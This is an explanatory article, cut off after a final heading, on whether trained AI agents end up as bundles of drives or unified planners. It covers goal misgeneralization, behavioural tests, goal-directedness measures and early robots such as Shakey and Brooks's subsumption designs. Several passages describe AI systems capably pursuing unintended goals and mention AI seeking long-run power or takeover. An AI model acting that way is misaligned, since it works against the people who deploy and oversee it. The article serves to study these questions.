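# Whether trained agents become bundles of drives or unified planners

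## Drives, planners and trained agents

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings and acts on them, with some effect on what it observes next. Delivery robots, chess programs and language models that edit files on a computer are all agents. Researchers have organized agents in two ways. Some agents work through drives, which are parts that push towards certain actions or results when a trigger is present. A low battery, for example, might trigger a push towards the charger. Others work through a planner, a part that picks actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. Engineers who build a robot by hand choose one organization or a mix of the two. Most of today's AI systems are trained instead, so nobody makes that choice, and which organization a trained agent ends up with is an open question.

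### A robot that collects cups

Suppose an office robot has to take used cups to the kitchen while keeping its battery charged and staying out of people's way.

A programmer could build a cup-collecting robot from three drives. The collecting drive triggers when the camera shows a cup, and it steers the robot to the cup and then to the kitchen. The charging drive triggers when the battery falls below 20 per cent and steers towards the charging dock. The avoidance drive triggers when a person is within a metre and steers away. Each drive computes its steering command from its own sensor readings, independently of the other two. Since all three can trigger at once and the robot has only one set of wheels, the programmer adds a priority rule: avoidance overrides charging, and charging overrides collecting. Arbitration is any rule or mechanism that turns competing demands into one action. An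 agent that runs on several drives and arbitration between them, with no overall aim, is a bundle of drives.

Suppose the battery is at 22 per cent, a cup is in view at the far end of a corridor, and someone is standing halfway along it. The robot sets off for the cup, but close to the person the avoidance drive takes over and the robot backs away. Once it is more than a metre from the person, the collecting drive takes over and it sets off again. Although every drive is working exactly as the programmer wrote it, the robot shuttles back and forth until the person moves, or until the battery drops below 20 per cent and the robot heads for the dock.

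The second design has the same wheels and sensors, but it also has a model of the office, meaning a part that predicts what would follow from each thing the robot might do. It has a score for the results too. Say the score is the number of cups in the kitchen by evening, minus five for every time the robot comes within a metre of someone. With some invented forecasts, and counting a robot that runs flat as returning no cups at all, the choice in the corridor might look like this:

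| Option | Chance of running flat | Cups by evening if it keeps running | Expected close passes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the cup now | 10% | 12 | 0.5 | 0.9 × 12 − 5 × 0.5 = 8.3 |
| Wait for the person to leave, then fetch it | 30% | 12 | 0 | 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 |
| Charge first, then fetch it | 0% | 11 | 0.1 | 11 − 5 × 0.1 = 10.5 |

This robot goes to the dock straight away, at 22 per cent battery, although it has no rule about 20 per cent. Charging is not part of the score, but the planner chooses it because a robot with a flat battery returns no cups. In the bundle, charging is a separate drive that would operate the same way in an office with no cups.

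The planner is a unified planner if it ranks all consequences by this one standard in every situation. A robot whose drives determine its destination, and which uses planning only to find a short route there, is not a unified planner.

Connell (1989), in *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, described a real counterpart to this example, a working robot that collected empty soda cans in an ordinary office with people walking about. It was run by more than 40 independent behaviours spread over a loose network of 24 processors. The robot found cans with a laser rangefinder, picked them up with an arm and brought them home using a compass and proximity sensors. Connell wrote that its only goal was to collect and return cans. That fairly describes what the robot did for its owners, but it leaves open whether a single goal was at work inside. Since the behaviours were independent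 and so numerous, the natural reading is that there was no such goal.

### Policy, reward and gradient training

A policy is the mapping from what an agent observes to what it does. In principle, someone could write out either cup robot's policy as an enormous table that lists an action for every possible history of sensor readings. The table would not necessarily show whether the actions came from three drives or a planner.

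Reward is a number that measures how well a learning system is doing. For the cup robot, it might be +1 whenever a cup reaches the kitchen, −5 for a close pass and 0 the rest of the time. Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error. The learner tries actions, receives rewards, and shifts towards the actions that led to more reward in total. It isn't told which action was correct, as it would be if it learned from labelled examples. The reward for an action can also come later. Charging brings the robot no reward at the time, but a robot that never charges soon stops getting any.

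In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes such a network as layers of connected nodes, with a number called a weight for the strength of each connection. The network learns its task from data, while conventional software follows instructions that a person wrote.

Gradient training is the procedure that sets the weights. It adjusts them in small steps that raise reward or, where the right answers are known, lower error. At each step it estimates, for every weight, whether a slight increase would help or hurt, and moves the weight a little in the better direction. If $J$ stands for expected reward and $\alpha$ for a small step size, each weight $w$ becomes

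$$w + \alpha \frac{\partial J}{\partial w}$$

and the procedure starts over, a great many times. Language models usually go through this first with prediction error, learning to predict text, and only later with reward.

Nothing in the formula refers to drives, planners or aims. A change in the weights survives if it improves the network's behaviour, however it alters the network's internal workings. This is the big difference from the hand-built robot. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) explain in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that programmers choose the objective and the learning algorithm, and the learning algorithm finds the rest. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. On their account, whether a system is an optimizer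 depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching and the cap does none.

The reward is part of the training process, whereas the planner's score, if there is one, is part of the trained agent and steers it once training is over. Training keeps whatever internal score happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour, rather than copying the reward into the agent. It may equally well keep an arrangement with no score.

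Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that when two settings of a network's weights do equally well in training, which one training produces depends on the network's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and on chance, such as the random weights it started from. One such setting could produce a bundle of drives and the other a planner, so reward alone might not determine which the agent becomes.

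Developers therefore have to find out afterwards what they have made, and their guesses can be wrong. In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers expected the model Claude 3.5 Haiku to write a rhyming couplet word by word and find the rhyme at the end of the line. They found instead that it chose candidate rhyme words before starting the second line and then wrote towards one of them. When they suppressed the planned word "rabbit" inside the model, it finished the line with "habit". They also found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other working out its last digit. Both tasks are small compared with running an agent, but the same network had learned something like planning for one and something like a committee for the other, and its developers had designed neither.

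### The wrong aim in a new office

Agents rarely work in exactly the conditions they trained in, and a difference between the two is called a distribution shift. The cup robot might meet a new building, different cups, or staff with different habits. An agent can also cause a shift by succeeding. If the robot gets good enough at its job, it will end up in an office with no cups left, which it may never have seen in training.

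Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal after a distribution shift. For example, a robot trained to find cups in an office where every cup stood by a window may have learned to go to windows. In a new office where the cups are on desks, it would then drive skilfully from window to window.

"By a window" is a proxy here, something that correlates with reward during training but may not later. The reward itself had no flaw, since it was given for cups and only for cups, but in that office a robot that headed for windows would have received the same reward as one that headed for cups. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where all the doors happen to be red. If the agent is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it might go for either.

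This fault differs from goal misspecification, in which designers choose the wrong reward. If the designers rewarded the robot for every cup that arrived in the kitchen, and it learned to take half-full cups from people's desks, the fault would lie in the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) distinguishes the two faults and notes that one system can have both.

It also differs from incompetence. A robot that drove into walls in the new office would have lost its skills, but the window robot has kept its skills and put them to the wrong use. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) first demonstrated the fault in trained game-playing agents in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that it may be more dangerous than incompetence, because an incompetent agent can cause accidents, while one that capably pursues the wrong goal can bring about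 arbitrarily bad outcomes.

A bundle of drives can show goal misgeneralization too, although the word "goal" might suggest that only planners can. Under the definition that Shah and colleagues use, an agent misgeneralizes if its behaviour in the new setting fits some unintended goal while it still has the abilities that the intended goal requires. The agent does not need to represent a goal internally.

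The effects of the error depend on how the robot is organized. If the window robot is a bundle of drives, and its collecting drive triggers on windows, it approaches any window it sees. In a basement without windows, that drive never triggers, and the robot still charges its battery and keeps clear of people. The error affects only the collecting drive, and only when the robot sees a window.

Suppose instead that the robot is a unified planner whose score counts visits to windows. It now uses all its abilities to pursue this mistaken goal. From the basement, it plans a route upstairs. It charges its battery to reach more windows, and it looks for another route if a closed door is in the way. Whether it still avoids people depends on whether passing close to them lowers the score it learned.

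These cases differ in how broadly the wrong aim applies and how competently the agent pursues it. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) discuss both in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. They are most concerned about what they call broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods, at large scales, across many tasks or in unprecedented situations. They also consider an agent that plans with one learned model of how the world changes and another of what counts as good. Improving the model of the world usually makes an agent more reliable. But if its model of what counts as good is off, the improvement can make matters worse, because the agent plans more effectively towards the wrong result. For example, the window robot would find more windows if it had a better map of the building.

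A planner's aim doesn't always apply in more situations than a drive does, though. The aim might apply in only one building, and the drive might have a trigger so common that the drive is almost always active.

### Two disputes about one question

Roboticists were arguing about drives and planners well before anyone worried about trained agents. In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, began building mobile robots on a design called subsumption, in which simple layers run in parallel and higher layers override the signals of lower ones. He opposed the established practice of having a robot model its surroundings and plan before it moved. The title of his paper *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) reflects his view that an animal can get about in the world well without the sort of deliberation that chess requires. The dispute was about engineering, so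 both sides could build their robots and compare how well they coped in a corridor and what they cost to run.

The second dispute is in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. It concerns whether superhuman AI would coherently optimize for one thing or look more like "a mishmash of contextually activated desires", in the words of the introduction to Daniel Filan's 2023 interview with the researcher Quintin Pope on the podcast AXRP. Ngo and colleagues lean towards the first view. They expect trained systems to plan increasingly towards internally represented goals, because planning makes good use of limited data and helps with tasks that unfold over a long time. They allow that one system may learn several goals, and compare the result to a person with conflicting psychological drives. Pope leans towards the second view. He is a proponent of shard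 theory, which, according to a summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), treats human values as influences on decisions that particular contexts activate.

The roboticists wanted to know whether drives or planning works better, and the alignment researchers want to know which one training will produce. The first answer bears on the second because gradient training keeps what earns reward. If drives outperform planning on some kind of task, that is a reason to expect drives in agents trained on it, and the same goes for planning. This is not conclusive, because a programmer can write a planner directly, while gradient training has to reach one through small changes to the weights, starting from a network that does nothing useful.

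## How to tell a bundle of drives from a planner

To recognize either organization in a trained network, researchers need definitions precise enough to test.

### The definitions

For each action $a$ that is open to the agent, a planner's model gives a probability to each possible future $f$, in the light of the history $h$ of everything the agent has observed and done so far. The score $U$ gives each future a number. The planner picks

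$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_f P(f \mid h, a)\, U(f)$$

which is the action with the highest expected score. No real planner can sum over every future, so in practice it compares a few and approximates the rest. It is a unified planner if the same $U$ applies whatever the history.

In a bundle, each drive $i$ has its own inputs $o_i$ and gives each action a score $d_i(o_i, a)$, which is zero for every action when the drive's trigger is absent. An arbitration rule $A$ takes all the drives' scores and returns one action:

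$$a^* = A\big(d_1(o_1,\cdot),\, \dots,\, d_n(o_n,\cdot)\big)$$

For the cup robot, $A$ was a priority rule. Another common rule adds up each action's scores and takes the action with the highest total. That total is still not a $U$, because it measures how strongly the drives push towards an action, whereas $U$ assigns values to futures.

Both formulas describe what goes on inside the agent. A bundle must have at least two drives, and their scores must not all derive from one common $U$. Without these conditions, one could call a whole planner a drive and classify the agent as a bundle with a single drive.

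### One aim or several, stored or predicted

People often treat having one goal and planning as the same property. But the number of aims an agent has is one question, and whether its actions come from stored responses or from predicted consequences is another. (A stored response is an action tied to a situation in advance, so that no search is needed when the situation occurs.) All four combinations are possible:

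| | Stored responses | Predicted consequences |
|---|---|---|
| One aim | A robot that follows a table of actions, which a planner worked out beforehand for a single score | The cup robot that plans with one score for cups and close passes |
| Several aims | The cup robot with three drives | A robot whose collecting and charging drives each plan a route, with a priority rule between them |

A programmer could build the robot with one aim and stored responses by running a planner overnight on every situation that might come up, saving its choices, and deleting the planner. The next day, everything the robot did would serve one score, but it would be looking up saved choices rather than predicting what its actions would lead to.

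The robot with two planning drives can be quite clever, but each drive plans only for its own aim. If a slightly longer route to the cup passed the charging dock, the collecting drive would still choose the shorter one.

A unified planner can care about many things. Its score might have terms for cups, close passes, scratched furniture and noise. These terms still form one standard because they trade off at fixed rates. For example, five cups make up for one close pass on any day and in any corridor.

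Sometimes the line between a many-term planner and a set of planning drives disappears. Suppose each drive rates every action by the expected value of its own aim $u_i$, and arbitration adds the ratings with fixed weights $w_i$. Since expectations add,

$$\sum_i w_i\, E[u_i \mid h, a] = E\Big[\sum_i w_i u_i \,\Big|\, h, a\Big]$$

and the right-hand side is just a unified planner with $U = \sum_i w_i u_i$. The equation requires all the drives to use the same predictions, including the same assumption about what the robot will do after this action. If each drive assumes that it will control the wheels from then on, the sum mixes futures that cannot all happen. And if the weights change from one situation to the next, there is no single standard.

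*Two Tales of AI Takeover*, an essay sceptical of two well-known arguments that AI will seize power, draws a similar distinction. It calls a system internally coherent if its parts push towards the same end, and behaviourally flexible if it gets round obstacles to that end. A cactus is coherent but not flexible, since it grows spines to deter animals even in a greenhouse. The essay's example of an agent with a goal is a rat that has learned to walk three steps to a lever and press it. If an experimenter moves the rat six steps away from the lever, it will probably walk six steps. That rules out a fixed sequence of movements, but it is not evidence of planning, because a drive that steers towards any lever in view would also take the rat six steps.

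### Two senses of "context-independent"

*Two Tales of AI Takeover* calls a preference context-independent if its content stays much the same from one training episode to the next, as when an agent values diamonds in every episode. People can also call a drive context-independent when it computes its push from its own inputs alone, without using a shared goal, a plan or the other drives. This second sense is more useful for comparing drives with planners, and it fits all three of the cup robot's drives.

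A context-dependent drive affects the agent's choices only in some kinds of situation. Despite its name, it may well compute its effect without input from the agent's other drives in those situations.

A drive that rarely triggers is easy to mistake for a context-dependent one. Suppose the cup robot has learned to steer round wet floors, and the only wet floors in training were in the kitchen. Its drive might always be present but have had nothing to do outside the kitchen, or it might exist only in the kitchen. Write the drive's influence as $w(c)\,d(o,a)$, where $w(c)$ is its weight in context $c$. Outside the kitchen, $d$ was always zero in training, so the product was zero whether $w$ was 1 or 0, and both drives fit the training data perfectly. The first time someone mops the corridor, the robot will go round the wet patch if its drive is always present, but straight through it if the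 drive exists only in the kitchen.

An AI that seeks long-run power and an AI with a collection of aims tailored to its training could behave identically in training and very differently afterwards, according to *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on predicting what will motivate AI systems.

### Every policy maximizes something

An observer cannot settle the matter by checking whether an agent's behaviour maximizes some score, because all behaviour does. Take any policy $\pi$ that picks a definite action after each history, and define

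$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \pi \text{ takes action } a \text{ after history } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Any policy can be described as maximizing a reward function that gives 1 when the agent does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. By this standard, even the robot that shuttles back and forth in front of a person in the corridor is a perfect maximizer. Any planner can likewise be described as a bundle of drives if we assign it a separate drive for every situation, each pushing for whatever the agent does there.

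This $U$ predicts nothing, because nobody can write it down without already knowing what the agent will do. To make a prediction, an observer has to restrict $U$ to outcomes, such as cups in the kitchen, and hold it fixed while the surroundings change.

Even that may not be enough. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) describe a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to maximize a known outcome, which also depends on blood pressure. They give two models of how the treatments work that make identical predictions for every patient seen so far. The predictions differ when a second drug holds new patients' blood pressure at one value. Under one model, the first treatment then succeeds 20 per cent of the time and the second 80 per cent. Under the other, the figures are 80 and 40 per cent. The AI could be using either model, so someone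 who has only watched it cannot know which treatment it will choose. The paper also proves that an observer can sometimes rule out some choices, which is easier when the new conditions were already common in training.

This example assumes that the AI is a planner with a known aim. When the AI's organization is also unknown, the best an experimenter can do is change its surroundings in a way that should make drives and planners act differently.

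### The locked door

Suppose the cup robot's battery is at 60 per cent at noon. All the remaining cups are in a wing that has its own kitchen but no charging dock. The door will lock behind the robot until evening, and spending the afternoon there uses 70 per cent of a full battery.

With the battery at 60 per cent, the planner charges before going through the door because it predicts that it will otherwise run flat. The bundle's charging drive is inactive at that level, so its collecting drive takes the robot through the door. When the battery falls below 20 per cent, a little over halfway through the afternoon, the robot drives back to the door, which is now locked, and stays there until it runs flat.

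A planner can fail this test too, if it doesn't know about the lock. So the experimenter has to separate what the robot knows from how it chooses. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to do this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, move through grid mazes one step at a time, and trained a small network to reconstruct the model's representation of the maze from its internal activity. On average, 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right in the reconstructed one. The reconstructions were blurry, but they suggest that much of what looked like weak pursuit of the goal came from an inaccurate representation of the maze.

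A bundle could also pass if the robot trained in buildings with locking doors, because it might have learned a drive that triggers on such a door whenever the battery is below 80 per cent. The experimenter can avoid this problem by using a hazard that never came up in training, such as a lift that shuts down at one o'clock.

A charging drive is harder to detect if it forecasts the battery level and triggers when the forecast falls below 20 per cent before the robot can next reach a dock. This drive would handle doors, lifts and anything else its forecast covers. A robot with such a drive does predict consequences, so it deserves to pass, but it still has several aims. The experimenter could reveal this by permanently removing all the cups, since a planner that charges only for the sake of cups would then stop charging.

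### Cups that lose their value

Psychologists who study animal learning use a test called outcome devaluation. They train a rat to press a lever for food. Then, away from the lever, they make the food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill. When the rat returns to the lever, which now delivers nothing, it will press less if it was pressing because it expected that food, but will carry on if it was pressing out of habit.

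Suppose the kitchen pays a deposit on every cup the cup robot collects, and overnight the deposit drops to zero. The robot receives the new price list in the morning, before it sees any cups. A planner scored on the total deposits it collects will leave the cups where they are. If the robot is a bundle of drives, seeing a cup still triggers its collecting drive, so it keeps collecting cups until further training weakens that drive. The test depends on the first few cups, because after that even a bundle may have learned from the missing reward.

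The planner in the original office example would also keep collecting, since its score counted cups, not deposits. Continuing to collect could therefore come from a stored response or from a planner whose aim the experimenter failed to devalue. Stopping is better evidence of planning, but a bundle of drives can also stop if the deposit is one of the collecting drive's inputs, perhaps because deposits varied during training.

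An experiment by Arghal and colleagues comes fairly close to a devaluation test on a language model. When a locked door blocked the way through a maze, the model fetched the key every time. The researchers then removed the door but left the key. The model still reached its goal in 98.9 per cent of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17 per cent of them, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in its instructions.

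This isn't a true devaluation, since the model had not first learned in these mazes that keys are useful. Still, its pull towards keys whether or not there is a door looks like a drive. The model also ignored the key in many runs, as one would expect of a planner, so one agent may well have both drives and planning.

### How much a clever bundle has to know

A bundle might pass one surprise test because it happens to have the right trigger. Passing a great many takes knowledge of the surroundings, and Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, worked out how much. They consider an agent that receives goals made up of as many as $n$ steps. For every such goal, its chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. They prove that an observer can then estimate, from the agent's choices alone, the probability $P$ that a given action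 in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The observer does this by offering the agent a choice of bets. For example, the cup robot might have to try a sticky door many times. With its first move, it bets either that the door will stick at most $k$ times or that it will stick more than $k$ times, and it succeeds if it is right. The observer raises $k$ until the robot switches bets, and the switching point shows roughly how often the door sticks. For a perfect agent, goals of 51 steps and a door that sticks half the time, the formula puts the estimate within 0.1 of the true rate.

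The proof assumes that the agent can see the whole state of its environment and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but its bound is looser and it requires $\delta$ to be below one half. However, Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be perfect at goals only one step ahead without its choices revealing anything about these probabilities.

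So a bundle that can handle many kinds of long, unfamiliar tasks must contain information that amounts to a model of its world, even if that information is scattered among the drives. But the bundle might not use this information to plan. The theorem also doesn't establish how many aims an agent has, because it assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal it is given.

### Putting a number on goal-directedness

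The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we are justified in treating a system as having goals when this helps us predict its behavior. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turned that idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

In their simplest example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right, with equal probability, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. Suppose the mouse's goal is cheese, with $U = 1$ for getting it and $U = -1$ for missing it. The method compares the mouse with a family of imaginary agents that pursue this $U$ more or less reliably and are otherwise as random as possible. In situation $s$, such an agent takes action $a$ with probability

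$$\pi_\beta(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta E[U \mid a, s]}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta E[U \mid a', s]}}$$

At $\beta = 0$ the agent tosses a coin, and as $\beta$ grows it chooses the cheese more and more reliably. The best match for the mouse is $\beta = \ln 2$, which gives exactly 80 per cent. The measure is the amount by which this best match predicts the mouse better than a coin toss does, in average log probability:

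$$(0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2) - \ln 0.5 = -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19$$

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from where the cheese is.

If nobody knows the goal, the method searches over possible scores for the one that best predicts the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues point out that the triviality problem returns if these scores can depend on the agent's own actions, because every policy that never acts at random then gets the maximum result. They avoid this by letting the scores depend only on chosen outcomes, such as where the cheese ends up. The result depends heavily on that choice, and may be misleadingly low for an agent that pursues an outcome that was left out.

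The measure is not designed to separate bundles from planners. On an ordinary day the robot with three drives might deliver cups almost as reliably as the planner, and so score almost as high. The difference would appear only if someone measured both robots again with the locked door. MacDermott and colleagues similarly suggest, for future work, that deliberate changes to the surroundings might distinguish true goals from spurious ones.

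Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no measure of this kind can be objective. Some of their objections involve odd cases, such as a maze with no cheese, where a mouse that wanders at random does as well as one that searches. The measure gives every mouse zero in that maze, which seems reasonable, since none of them has had a chance to show what it is after.

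Their objection about granularity is more serious. A mouse that goes to the cheese might want this piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and finer distinctions are always possible. This weakens the devaluation test, because the experimenter has to know which outcome to devalue. It weakens the locked-door test less, since charging before the door closes makes sense whether the robot is after cups or crockery in general. They also show that when two mice react to each other, the calculation can quickly become too large to carry out.

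Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside the agent also has problems, because different mechanisms can implement the same goal and part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse looking for cheese may represent only something yellow. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then tried to train a classifier to identify each network's task from its weights alone. The classifier did no better than chance. This suggests that goals are hard to read from raw weights, but it doesn't test the more common method of reading a network's activity while it works, which Arghal and colleagues used with the mazes.

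### A thermostat, a lookup table and a homeostatic agent

A simple thermostat turns the heating on when the room falls below 19 degrees. It has one stored response and, if its owner's purpose counts as its own, one aim. It isn't a planner, because it won't start heating early when a cold night is forecast, and it isn't a bundle, because it has no competing drives to arbitrate between. It could still score high on a measure of goal-directedness, because the temperature predicts its behaviour very well.

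A lookup table that lists an action for every possible history is a harder case for these tests. It only retrieves stored responses, but if a planner had filled it in, it would pass the locked-door test, the devaluation test and any other test of behaviour, because it already includes every history an experimenter could create. However, with only ten possible sensor readings at each step, there are $10^{100}$ sequences of readings over 100 steps, far more than the roughly $10^{80}$ atoms in the observable universe. A real agent can store only a tiny part of such a table, so if it keeps passing tests that its designers did not anticipate and its training did not cover, it must be working out at least some of its actions on the spot.

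A homeostatic agent keeps several internal quantities near their proper levels, as an animal does with its water, food and temperature. One way to express its overall need is

$$D = \sum_i w_i\,(x_i - x_i^*)^2$$

where $x_i$ is the current level of a quantity, $x_i^*$ is its proper level and $w_i$ is its importance. An agent like this could be organized either way. If thirst triggers drinking and hunger triggers eating, with a rule for when both occur, it is a bundle. If it predicts how $D$ will develop and chooses actions to keep the total low, it is a unified planner whose score has many terms. Before crossing a desert the planner drinks although it isn't thirsty, and the bundle sets off without drinking.

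Devaluing food by feeding an agent until it is full gives a result that is harder to interpret if the agent might be a bundle of drives, because a bundle also stops working for food once its hunger drive switches off. Experimenters can deal with this by training an animal to make two responses for two different foods and then letting it fill up on one of them. If both responses depended on a general hunger drive, they would weaken about equally. An animal that connects each response with its own food should mainly give up the one that earns the food it has just eaten.

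## Planning robots and subsumption robots

The research institute SRI developed Shakey, the best known of the early planning robots, in the late 1960s. An operator typed a goal on a teletype, such as getting a certain block into a certain room, and Shakey drove around a few specially prepared rooms to achieve it. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks 1991) describes how this worked. Shakey's television camera sent pictures to a computer off the robot, which turned them into statements in formal logic about what was where and added these to a stored model of the rooms. A planning program called STRIPS then used only these statements to find a sequence of actions that led to the goal. Other programs broke each action down into small movements, which Shakey carried out while checking its bump sensor and measuring how far its wheels had turned.

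STRIPS described each action by its conditions and its effects. Pushing a block through a door might look like this:

| Push block B from room 1 to room 2 | |
|---|---|
| Must be true beforehand | B is in room 1, Shakey is next to B, and a door joins the two rooms |
| Becomes true | B and Shakey are in room 2 |
| Stops being true | B and Shakey are in room 1 |

If the goal is "B is in room 2", the program looks for an action with that effect and finds pushing B through the door. Any condition of the push that doesn't yet hold becomes a new goal. If Shakey is in room 3, the finished plan is to drive to room 1, go up to B and push it through the door. The program plans by predicting the consequences of actions, and it scores a sequence only by whether it reaches the goal.

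### Sense, plan, act

Gat, a roboticist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California, calls this cycle sense-plan-act in the history *On Three-Layer Architectures*. Until about 1985, Gat writes, researchers concentrated almost entirely on building world models and on planning. They thought carrying out a plan was as easy as running a finished computer program, so any intelligence had to be in the planner.

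Gat describes two typical failures. One is that planning takes time, so the surroundings may change before the plan is ready. If the cup robot spends a minute working out a route and someone parks a trolley in the corridor during that minute, the plan will be based on a model of the corridor that doesn't include the trolley.

The other failure happens while the robot carries out the plan. Suppose the plan is to drive four metres, turn left through a door and keep going. If the wheels slip and the robot covers only three metres, the left turn takes it into a wall, and every later step starts from a place the plan did not account for. Roboticists called this "running researcher syndrome", because someone had to chase the robot and press its emergency stop.

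One remedy is to check the result of each step and plan again when something is wrong. Shakey could recover from some errors, and its builders tested it with a "gremlin", a person who secretly moved a block during a run. Shakey didn't see the block move, but it might detect the change later if it affected what the robot was doing. However, the gremlin usually moved a block only once in a run of many hours. People walking through an office change it every few seconds, and Shakey was extremely slow.

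Most of Shakey's computing went into interpreting pictures and building the model, and relatively little into planning, even though SRI had made the rooms as easy to see as possible. The walls were a uniform colour with dark baseboards, each block had faces of different colours, and the rooms contained almost nothing else. Brooks wrote that twenty years later no mobile robot working in a more ordinary setting, such as an office, had matched everything Shakey did.

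World models also caused trouble in a much larger project. In the early 1980s the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency sponsored a vehicle meant to follow a paved road in daylight using cameras. The first programs tried to build a three-dimensional model of the road and plan a path along it, but the models were sometimes badly wrong. Teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon University got their vehicles to drive by replacing the model with programs that picked out the road in each picture and steered to stay on it. Brooks told this story in support of his own approach, but the engineers dropped the model because they needed a working vehicle, not because they were defending a theory.

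### Brooks's layers

Brooks published his alternative, subsumption, in 1986. Brooks describes how the first robot of this kind, Allen, worked with three layers of control.

The lowest layer kept Allen away from things. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from whatever had caused it, and the push weakened with the square of the distance. If $r_i$ is the distance to obstacle $i$ and $\hat{\mathbf r}_i$ is the direction towards it, the total push is proportional to

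$$\mathbf F = -\sum_i \frac{\hat{\mathbf r}_i}{r_i^2}$$

so an obstacle one metre away pushes four times as hard as one two metres away. When the total was large enough, Allen moved in that direction. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was right in front of it while it was driving forwards. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room and scurried off when anyone approached.

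The second layer made Allen wander. About every ten seconds it generated a random heading, added the pushes from obstacles, and sent the sum to the wheels in place of the first layer's command. The stop reflex kept working as before.

The third layer used the sonar to look for distant places and steered towards them. Its heading replaced the random one, but the pushes away from obstacles were still added to it, so Allen did not always go where the third layer steered. That layer therefore had to track the robot's actual movement from its wheels and send corrections.

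Each layer was a network of finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is always in one of a small number of states and changes state when, for example, a message arrives or a timer runs out. Wires carry messages between the machines, and a higher layer can interfere with a wire in two ways. Inhibition blocks the messages leaving a machine. Suppression blocks the messages entering a machine and replaces them with the higher layer's messages. In the version Brooks described in 1990, each interfering message takes effect for two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds, so the higher layer has to keep sending them. If it stops, the layer below regains control almost at once.

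Allen was therefore a bundle of drives, arbitrated mainly by letting one drive override another (other methods include voting). Such a bundle can run on very little hardware. Tom and Jerry, two toy cars with four simple infrared sensors each, avoided obstacles, wandered about and followed moving objects, using three layers that fitted on a single chip with 256 logic gates. According to Gat, subsumption robots were already speeding around the lab while sense-plan-act robots were still computing their plans.

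Brooks did not at first present subsumption as a break with planning. As Gat points out, Brooks's 1986 paper allowed that each layer might do some sensing, modeling and planning for its own task. But the layers Brooks built were simple networks with no plans in them.

### Doing without a central model

By 1990 Brooks was arguing that a robot needs no central model of its surroundings. He wrote that "the world is its own best model" because it is always up to date and contains every detail. The robot only has to sense the right parts of it often enough.

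Brooks also argued from evolution. Single-celled life arose about 3.5 billion years ago and the first vertebrates about 550 million years ago, whereas people have been writing for less than 5,000 years. He concluded that perceiving and moving are the hard part of intelligence, and that reasoning is fairly simple once they are in place. He considered the opposite explanation, that progress sped up because symbols were the key invention, and replied that robots built around symbols performed worse than his. In 1990 that was a reasonable reply for moving around without collisions, but few robots of either kind had been tested on anything harder.

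Brooks allowed each layer to represent the parts of the world it needed, but he rejected explicit representations of goals and any single model of the whole world. Some critics thought he rejected all internal representation, but he denied this in 1991.

His example was Toto, a robot that Maja Mataric programmed in his laboratory to build and use a map. When Toto recognized a new landmark, such as a wall or a corridor, a spare group of finite-state machines assigned itself to that landmark and linked to the groups for neighbouring landmarks. To send Toto to a landmark, a higher layer activated that landmark's group. The activation spread from neighbour to neighbour, adding up the length of the path as it went. When it reached the group for Toto's current position, it gave the direction of the shortest route.

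Toto was a planner of sorts, since it chose between routes by their predicted lengths, although it had no central program to compare them. When several destinations were active at once, it went to the nearest. So an agent can plan without a central model. Müller (2007), in *Is there a Future for AI without Representation?*, similarly concludes that rejecting central control is what sets Brooks's proposal apart, and that Brooks's systems have as much or as little representation as traditional AI.

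### Herbert, Tooth and Rocky III

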